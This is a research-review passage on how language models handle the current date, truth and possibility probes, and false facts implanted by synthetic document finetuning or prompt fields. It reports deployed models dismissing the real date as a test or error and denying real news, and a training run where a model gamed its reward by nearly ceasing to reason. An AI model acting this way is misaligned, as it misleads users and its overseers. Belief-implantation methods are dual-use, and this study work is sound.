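A model might also select a tense by retrieving an event's date and comparing it with the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 29 prompts that named events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". They used four versions of OLMo 2, whose training data ended in 2023. The past tense dominated throughout, even for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, and finetuning strengthened this tendency.

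The models do not seem to choose the tense by working out the event's date, but this test has limits. A model's training data cannot include the date of an event that nobody had foreseen by its cutoff, and researchers cannot name real events from the distant future. The wording may also favour the past tense, because people mostly write "During the Olympics, there" when describing Games that have already happened.

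In another test, the researchers asked for the most recent holder of a title or host of an event. The base models gave an answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of the prompts and an older one for 81%. More than half the time, the finetuned models declined to answer. The facts a model gives as current can therefore be much older than its associative year.

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact, as Hossain and colleagues found for office holders. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested the effects of a single reform, Vietnam's reduction of its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. Of 67 models, at least 20 had learned about the reform, but 14 of these gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Including a date in the question raised this share to as much as 100%.

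The position of the date matters too. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Even with this date, ten of 12 models gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. Most models did better when the same date was in the question itself.

Getting a model to treat an earlier date as the present is also difficult. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling models their knowledge ended in January 2023 did not stop them from using what they knew about later events, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential election. A prompt changes the year a model states more easily than it changes which facts the model uses.

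### Effects on unrelated answers

A date in the prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Many chat systems insert the current date automatically, so the same question produces a slightly different prompt each day. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six models on four standard benchmarks. Replacing one date from 2024–2026 with another changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes mostly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points.

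In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with dates throughout 2024. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst dates reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. With so many dates, even random variation can produce a large gap between the extremes. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also varied, by up to 4 points over one week.

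No date was consistently better, and in one Llama model, rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date. The models may be reacting to a small change in the prompt and not to the date's meaning, so these results are poor evidence that the date changed what the models took to be the present.

More extreme dates may have a different effect. When Zahran and colleagues searched all years for dates that disrupted the models, they found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a benchmark by 36.5 points. They attribute the large losses in the Llama models mostly to refusals, which suggests that the content of these dates mattered.

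### Models that reject the date

Some deployed models have treated the real date as a mistake or a trick. In April 2025, a user reported on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, that the model described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. When the user questioned this, the model's reply included an apology but still placed 3 April 2025 "only about a year from now".

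The model's response to another user was even less consistent. Karl_Ernst reported in *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* that the model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but advised rewriting a document to present events from January and March 2025 as future possibilities. This resembles the separation between the declarative and associative years, although nobody examined the model's activations.

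In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025. He reported that the model disputed that the year was 2025 and gave one explanation after another of how someone might be fooling it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024, and it accepted the date once it had live access to the internet.

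The problem also occurs outside Google. In *Kagi GLM 4.7 and Research Assistant mis-handle current date context*, a bug report about a search company's assistant, the model GLM-4.7 reasons that the supplied date, 6 May 2026, is "in the future relative to the current date". Such reports show that several models make this error, but they don't measure how often it happens.

Companies release models after their training data ends, so the cutoff is almost always a bad estimate of the present. A model with no other information would do better to assume a date a year or two later. Some models instead assume a date before their cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a report by the programmer Simon Willison that a Google model placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Most of the 13 base models also put the present before their cutoff.

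A missing web search can produce a similar failure. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a journalist from *Wired* that this had not happened. The version used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly two days later, and that the original error occurred because the system did not start a search. The missing search explains why the model lacked the news, but not why it denied the event instead of saying that it might have happened after its cutoff. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that ChatGPT blamed the "confusion" on causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

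A model may find accurate news of a recent event and still not treat the event as real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from about February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found the right name but wrote that its sources suggested "alternate reality or satire". It judged other search results to be simulated and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The user found its final answers nearly always reasonable. A correct answer about a recent event therefore does not show that the model treats the event as real. The written reasoning is not conclusive either, because it is also an output and does not show whether the model's activations distinguish these events from ones it accepts.

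## Whether an event is marked as possible, true or undecided

Researchers have found directions in models' activations that separate statements about possible events from statements about impossible ones, and other directions that separate true statements from false ones, but neither kind shows that an event happened.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines four categories of events, using ways to chill a drink as examples. Probable events are commonplace, such as chilling a drink with ice. Improbable events, such as chilling it with snow, are possible but rare, and impossible events, such as chilling it with fire, break a law of nature. The description of an inconceivable event, such as "chilling a drink using yesterday", contains an error of meaning, so it makes no sense to ask whether the event is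 possible.

For each pair of categories, the researchers built a *modal difference vector*. They took pairs of sentences that differed in category but in little else, and recorded the activation at the final full stop of each:

probable–impossible vector = average of (activation for the probable sentence − activation for its impossible partner)

The ice and fire sentences would supply one difference for this average. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (5, 1) for ice and (1, 2) for fire, so the difference is (4, −1). If a second pair of sentences gave a difference of (4, 1), the average would be (4, 0). To classify a new pair, we multiply each activation by this average, number by number, and add the results. Activations of (3, 7) and (2, 9) score 12 and 8, so the first sentence is classified as the probable one. Averaging has removed the influence of the second number, which varies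 for reasons unrelated to the category.

Lepori and colleagues compared this method with the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories available in three other datasets. One dataset contained misleading pairs, such as research funded by a traveller, which is improbable, and research funded by a microscope, which is inconceivable even though "microscope" fits the topic better. The vectors reliably distinguished the events in such pairs, while sentence probability was systematically wrong.

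Results for smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability did better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences. The threshold may not depend only on size, since four of the six small models belong to the old GPT-2 family.

The vectors also reflect people's doubts about borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict what share of people would call an event possible, using either the vectors or sentence probability. These are some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B:

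| Event | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers used them to steer two small models as they completed 30 sentences. In a sentence about measuring furniture, Gemma-2-2B normally named a tape measure or a ruler as the tool, but it named a telescope and a microscope when steered towards the impossible. When steered towards the inconceivable, it wrote that a child was fed with a smile. As expected, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to the completions as the steering went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Steering did not always work, however.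 Llama-3.2-3B still wrote that a ball was hit with a bat when steered towards the inconceivable. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, so the order might partly reflect how strongly each vector disturbed the model. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Even sorting an event correctly into these categories would not show whether it happened. Chilling a drink with ice is probable whether or not anyone has done it, and staying awake for days is improbable, but people sometimes do it. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (2021), a paper on detecting such distinctions in text, treats modality and whether an event happened as independent. "She was able to reach the shore" uses the language of possibility but implies that she reached it.

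### Truth probes and their sensitivity to context

Truth probes bear more directly on the question of what happened. Researchers train them on statements known to be true or false to find a direction in the model's activations along which true statements score higher. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that these directions generalize better across statement structures and topics in larger models. They also found that some of the activations involved affect the model's behavior.

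A statement's position along the direction depends on the surrounding text. Often it should, because the text may contain evidence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether irrelevant text also moves it. One of their questions asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. The premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports "December". The researchers replaced such premises with unrelated statements or random characters and measured the effect:

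relative error = |probability with irrelevant premise − probability with no premise| / |probability with relevant premise − probability with no premise|

For one probe of Llama 2 7B, trained without premises, relevant evidence supporting an answer raised the average probability the probe assigned to it from 0.50 to 0.78. The relative error averaged 0.90 for unrelated statements and 1.04 for random characters, so irrelevant text moved the probability about as far as evidence did. A probe trained with premises had lower errors, 0.56 and 0.43, but these are still large.

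The direction does seem to affect the model's inferences. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for a premise towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, answers that followed from the premise became less probable and answers that contradicted it became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

A conversation can reverse the direction's apparent meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with simple yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day", so that the probe would not just learn which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which a model made increasingly strange claims about chakras. Afterwards, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones,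 while the scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was being played.

A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had much less effect. Scores for related questions hardly changed after the model had apparently written it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts more to a role it is playing than to content explicitly presented as fiction. If so, its activations distinguish role-play from fiction, though the experiment does not identify a state that marks the story as fictional.

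Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. A probe may therefore give a high score to a statement about an event that happened only in a novel.

Ying and colleagues also found directions specific to each kind of truth. After they removed the most general directions from the activations, new probes trained on one kind of truth still separated true from false statements of that kind, but did little better than chance on the others. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly worsened its performance. So although probes can easily detect the general direction, it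 may have little to do with how the model reaches an answer. A direction specific to fiction separates true from false statements within stories, so it doesn't mark a statement as fictional.

### Statements the model cannot settle

A two-way truth probe can only answer true or false, even for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third answer, "neither". It defines a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if both fall short. With a threshold of 0.8, for instance, a statement with support of 0.6, and 0.4 for its negation, would be neither. If a two-way probe returns 0.6, the model may be uncertain, or the probe may just be poor at telling true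 statements from false ones.

The sAwMIL method reads the activations at every token, since the last one may not carry the relevant information. It first finds the tokens that best indicate each label, giving preference to those that complete the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then trains one probe for each of the labels true, false and neither, to separate that label from the other two, and converts the three scores into probabilities. Finally, it calibrates the output so that it can return several labels when the evidence is unclear.

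Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain. The three-way method classified statements better and transferred better between topics. A simpler three-way classifier did about as well as this method when both read only the last token. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from having a third class to learn.

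The directions for true and false were not exact opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, on a scale where 1 means they lie on one line and 2 means they are at right angles and equally strong. Steering along the "true" direction favoured correct completions over random ones, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a common two-way probe. However, another two-way probe reached 0.41, so the third class is not needed to find a direction that affects the output.

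It is less clear what "neither" corresponds to in the model. All the "neither" examples contained invented names, so the probe may detect unfamiliar words rather than a lack of support. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such statements as deliberately unfamiliar claims, not as proof that a model never saw the words in training.

Researchers also have to decide how to label statements about fiction. Ying and colleagues count a correct statement about a novel as true, but Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, count it as neither true nor false. They retrained probes with fictional or invented statements relabelled as true. In each of the three subject areas, fewer than 8% of the real truths that a probe had classified as true lost that classification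 after retraining. A probe can evidently separate real truths from falsehoods whether or not the researcher counts fiction as true, so its success does not show how the model classifies fiction.

The models' answers were much less stable than the probes' labels. When Dies and colleagues put 100 statements about invented cities before a question, the typical model rejected about half of the true city statements it had previously accepted. Statements about cities from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, had about half that effect.

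### The open future

Philosophers had a different reason for considering a third answer. Aristotle asked whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. If it is already true, the battle may seem unavoidable, and if it is false, the battle may seem impossible. One reply is that the statement is already true or false, but that this does not make the outcome inevitable. If the statement is true, it is true simply because the battle will take place, and we have to wait to find out.

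Others hold that the future is open and that the statement is not yet true or false. In 1920 the logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave such statements a third value, ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true. The negation of a statement with value *v* has the value 1 − *v*, and an "or" statement takes the higher value of its parts:

"There will be a battle or there will not" = max(½, 1 − ½) = ½

This is awkward because the whole sentence seems certain even if neither part is. Richmond Thomason responded by calling a statement true only if it is true in every possible continuation of history. Each continuation either contains a battle or does not, so the "or" sentence is true while each part remains undecided. Arthur Prior developed another view, on which "there will be a battle" means that one is bound to happen. On this view, "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false while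 the matter is open. John MacFarlane argues that whether the statement is true depends on when we assess it. It is undecided today, but if the battle takes place, people tomorrow can correctly say that the statement was true.

A "neither" reading from a probe would not favour any of these views. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" by what the model knows, and their examples are about invented places rather than future events. If a probe labelled "The bridge will open in 2040" as neither but "It will open in 2040 or it will not" as true, that would fit Thomason's account, but it would also fit ignorance about a settled future. A useful test would compare a die that someone has already rolled and covered with a die to be rolled tomorrow. The first result is settled but unknown, whereas the second may be open as well as unknown. If a model's activations represented openness, they should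 distinguish the two.

A recent test of behaviour uses such cases to separate "about the future" from "unknowable". Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, finetuned a model with three billion weights to decline questions that no evidence could settle. In the main tests, every unknowable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did. A model that declined anything about the future would therefore have scored perfectly. Aggarwal wrote 240 new questions to rule this out:

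| | About the present | About the future |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 72 | 48 |
| Unknowable | 54 | 66 |

An answerable question about the future might ask whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. An unknowable one about the present might ask what a covered die shows. The model declined none of the 48 answerable future questions and all 54 unknowable present ones, the opposite of what a rule based on tense would produce. To measure this without help from tense, Aggarwal compared questions within each column:

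discrimination = share of unknowable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

The model wrongly declined two of the 72 answerable questions about the present, so it scored 100 − 2.8 ≈ 97 points on those about the present. It scored 100 on those about the future. A second training run gave the same scores.

The ability depended on the prompt. The scores fell to 18–19 points for the present and 62–79 for the future when the format left no room for written reasoning. Words such as "fair", "hidden" and "covered" may also have helped the model, since they often appeared in unknowable questions. Aggarwal classified 39 of the 54 unknowable questions about the present as lacking information and only 15 as depending on chance. The experiment tested the model's answers but did not examine its activations, so it does not show whether the model represents the future as open or has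 only learned when to decline to answer.

### Four sentences about one bridge

A probe for *actuality*, meaning whether an event has happened, would have to separate the first of these sentences from the other three:

| Sentence | Does it present the opening as having happened? | Future tense | Framing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 2019. | Yes | No | No |
| The bridge will open in 2040. | No, it is still to come | Yes | No |
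| Suppose the bridge opened in 2019. | No, it is an assumption | No | Yes |
| In the novel, the bridge opened in 2019. | Only within the story | No | Yes |

No single column of cues identifies the first sentence, but two together do:

score = 1 − (1 if the sentence is in the future tense) − (1 if it has framing words)

The four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A linear probe can learn this sum, so it could classify all four sentences correctly even if the model had no representation of actuality.

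The date offers a further shortcut. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguish short from long time horizons with 98.8% to 99.5% accuracy in every model tested. A probe could probably tell 2019 from 2040 without reading anything about status. (Whether 2040 is in the future also depends on which year the model takes to be the present.)

To rule out tense and date as explanations, an experiment could add "The bridge was due to open in 2019 but never did", which is about the past but not about an actual opening. To rule out plausibility, it would need unlikely events that happened and likely ones that did not. To rule out wording, it could put "The bridge opened in 2019" after either "From the city archive" or "From the novel" and apply the probe only to the shared words. The probe should also work on frames it was not trained on, such as a dream. Because of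 the problem with invented cities, the names should be equally familiar throughout.

The labels also need care because a supposed event may still have happened, and a novel can mention a real bridge that did open in 2019. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (2018), a guide to labelling events in text, notes that schemes usually class future events as non-actual because they have not happened. Its own scheme can put them on the same main timeline as past events. The 2040 opening would therefore be grouped with fictional openings under the usual schemes, but could be grouped with the 2019 opening under this one.

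No published study seems to cross actuality with tense, date, plausibility and wording. The closest is *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), which tested three models, each with about three billion weights, on pairs of statements such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a movie, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility or reported speech. Every object's colour came from the same set of four, and the order of the statements varied, so the context could not be inferred from plausibility or position.

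Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that control which colour the model reports. They trained the directions so that replacing an activation's component along them with the one from another run would switch the answer from one context's colour to the other's. Four directions or fewer were enough. Directions trained on one kind of context also controlled the others, with a transfer score of 0.71 to 0.89 depending on the model. The models therefore seem to use the same mechanism across kinds of context to track which context a fact belongs to.

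This mechanism treats "yesterday" much like "in the painting", even though a cup that was green yesterday really was green and a cup in a painting may never have existed. It therefore doesn't mark whether something is actual. Steele and colleagues report that some differences between kinds of context remain within the shared directions, and one of these might mark actuality. But none of their contexts concerned the future, so the experiment covers only part of the comparison with the bridge.

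To test whether the model uses an event's status, a researcher could ask it whether people can cross the bridge today. If the bridge opened in 2019, the answer should normally be yes, but an opening in a novel is no reason to answer yes. The researcher could then move the activation for the novel's sentence along a proposed actuality direction. If the model's output changed to yes for the real bridge but still gave 2019 as the year in the novel, the direction would have changed the event's status without changing its content.

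## False facts trained into a model, and tests for belief

Researchers can also study how a model represents an event's status by training it on an event that never happened, then testing how far it treats that event as real. Because they wrote the false claim, they know which answers would follow from it and which would follow from the truth.

### Synthetic document finetuning

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then plans, writes and revises thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the claim in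 unrelated answers. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description, instead of these varied documents, did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the claim elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicts with what the model had already learned:

| Type of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
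|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

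The researchers compared finetuning with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to an object, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.

### Generalization, challenge and resemblance to known truths

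To test generalization, the researchers gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant but not asked about. After implanting the claim about cakes, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Finetuned and prompted models usually applied the implanted claims, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Edited models mostly did not, but direct editing was at a disadvantage because it works best on short links between two things, and the researchers had to break whole stories into single sentences.

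When models were told in a system prompt that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, finetuned models kept their false claims almost as often as before, while prompted models often dropped theirs. The result was the same in a four-turn debate against a model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning also made little difference to finetuned models; one noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. Egregious claims were the least robust. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

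The third test applied a truth probe, trained on general knowledge, to the network's internal activations. The probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though these often abandoned the claim when challenged. Either the probe measures something other than belief, or the prompted model accepts the claim until the conversation gives it a reason not to.

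In a stricter version, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained new probes to tell them apart. The probes flagged most of the false claims, but missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Flagging a claim does not prove that the model represents it as false. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store implanted events somewhat like suppositions. But the synthetic documents also used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

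The good results for events after the cutoff also call for some caution. The researchers implanted claims that surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, did not happen. The original model already tended to give answers that fit these claims, so such answers are weak evidence that training changed anything.

Labelling the documents as false did little to stop the model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document stating that its purpose was to make models believe something false, and this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a much larger model. In one example, the documents said that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and warned repeatedly that the story was false. The paper reports that training raised the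 belief rate across a set of such claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, although the model recognised the claims as false when the same documents were in its prompt.

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the prompt, the model stopped answering as if the claim were true. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

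### Claims placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a special "facts" field of its prompt. They placed each training document after a field containing the claim that the document assumed. They then put new claims in the field and measured the *belief rate*, the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the field or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

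On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase, reaching 0.86 with 10,000. These figures may include some answers that cite the prompt, since an appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 for 100 facts without such answers. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training facts. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the field in the prompt explicitly.

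The trained model was less likely to maintain a claim under push-back than models finetuned on a single claim. A simulated user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The trained model maintained the claim to the end in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the claim and never named its source. This raised the belief rate, but the reward was almost identical to the measure, so a model could score higher by no longer mentioning the source, without treating the claim any differently. In one failed run, the model almost stopped reasoning, so it had little opportunity to mention the source, and its belief rate reached 1.0. Before such training, a model's silence about the prompt is some evidence that it treats the claim as its own knowledge, but afterwards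 it may be silent only because silence was rewarded. On push-back, which the reward did not cover, the model improved only from 47% to 55%.

They used the Jacobian lens to look for evidence that was harder to train away. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over the middle layers. At the end of the field, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained on many claims averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so this measure gave almost no sign that the model distinguished them.

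That result could mean that the model accepts the claims, or that it has learned not to evaluate anything in the field. Training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which claims would survive push-back (the correlation was 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.37).

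Training on claims in the prompt did less damage to a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones than finetuning on a single claim did. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343 after finetuning on a single claim, and to 0.116 after training on claims in the prompt.

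### Events the model could not have known about

Relative to ordinary synthetic document finetuning, the prompt-trained models did worst on events dated after the training cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that because the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, it more often treats them as information from the prompt rather than as its own knowledge.

This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implanted events after the cutoff were the hardest to tell from real knowledge. But Sutradhar and Roger's claims were quite different, and include the discovery of a new fundamental force at CERN in March 2026, which is much less plausible than the absence of a surprising event. Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because finetuning on each claim separately worked better for the same events. A model that learned a claim from training documents has no source to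 cite for it, as it obviously would if the claim were in the prompt.

Citing a source also doesn't imply doubting it. Someone who read about an election result in a newspaper may mention the newspaper and fully believe the result. The model could only have learned of an event after the cutoff from the prompt, so it is correct to attribute the claim to the prompt, but the belief rate counts this as a failure. A low rate for these events therefore shows that the model keeps track of where the claim came from, but not that it represents the event as not having happened.

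When the field contained the claim that the actor Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026, Qwen3-8B introduced the announcement in its reasoning with the words "I remember that". In another answer, it assumed that the year was 2023 when it calculated a company's age. If it also assumed this when discussing Hanks, it was claiming to remember an event in its own future. The tests measured whether the model acts on a claim, so they don't show whether it places the event in the past.

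### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can apply them to the false claim that Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf, which he joined in 2022. Suppose that a model finetuned on documents containing this claim now repeats it.

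Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The false claim about Johnson can therefore still qualify as a belief if the same probe classifies ordinary facts correctly. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties, such as being widely accepted, coincide with truth in most test sets. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of one set of probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

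A coherent model gives consistent answers when claims are reworded, negated or combined. If it represents "Johnson rejected LIV Golf" as true, it should represent "Johnson joined LIV Golf" as false. Slocum and colleagues usually found this reversal when they used probes to test implanted claims. But the facts in a well-written novel are coherent too, so coherence can't show whether a model believes a claim or treats it as fiction.

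Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects. If a probe trained on general knowledge also reads the Johnson claim correctly, that is evidence of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic because, although a model could track truth differently for each subject, researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs about new subjects.

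Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. The model may leave Johnson out of a history of LIV Golf, but this does not show that the state the probe reads caused the omission. A direct test would be to push that state towards "false" and check whether Johnson reappears. The tests of generalization do not include this step, so use has the weakest support of the four.

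### Three accounts of one belief

These standards belong to a representational account, which treats a belief as an internal state with a certain content and role. In Chalmers's terms, the belief about Johnson would be dispositional, stored in the weights, and would become occurrent when a question activated it. Herrmann and Levinstein do not think every account of belief needs internal representations. They look inside the model partly because the behavioural evidence seemed too limited. For example, researchers can't pay a language model for winning a bet.

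A dispositional account defines belief by behaviour instead. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, we believe something if we tend to act in ways that would get us what we want if it and our other beliefs were true. On this account, if the model aims to write an accurate history and reliably leaves Johnson out, it has the belief, whatever a probe shows.

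Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to measure something close to this. They ask whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

log odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log odds of *z*

where *a* and *b* are fixed for each kind of question. They collected 16 kinds of output, including stated probabilities and bets, on cases such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

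The study used uncertain questions, but its method would also work on implanted claims. If the model gives a 95% probability that Johnson turned LIV down, its bets and plans should reflect that probability. The model trained on inverse cube gravity would probably fail this test, because its physics answers imply a high *z* and its criticism of that law implies a low one.

On a role-play account, the model is playing a character, and any belief belongs to the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on their identities 98% of the time. But for false claims that people of the period accepted, a truth probe's reading moved only 5% of the way from false to true, and the model defended these claims against a challenge only 14% of the time. Most implanted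 claims survived an instruction to say what the model "actually" believes. If the Johnson claim does too, it does not look like this kind of role-play.

Deeper role-play is harder to rule out. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried character training, which teaches the model a figure's worldview and has it describe itself in character. The model then defended the period's false claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, but the probe's reading moved only about 12% of the way toward true. On a dispositional account, the model would have many of the figure's beliefs. On a representational account, this is less clear, because the probe still reads the claims as closer to false. On a role-play account, the beliefs are the character's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that implanting a claim does not avoid these problems, since checking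 an implanted belief takes the same methods as checking any other.

Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter either. It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. This is known as Moore's paradox. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models largely recognise such sentences as odd, but the models' reasoning suggests that they apply a learned rule about the paradox instead of working out what the speaker believes. A model that declines to say "Johnson turned LIV down, but I don't believe it" may also be applying that rule.

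The accounts can also differ on whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to one running copy of it. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then split each run into several continuations and questioned them separately. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to a single running copy. A claim in the prompt would then belong to one conversation, whereas the Johnson claim is present in every conversation because it is in the weights.

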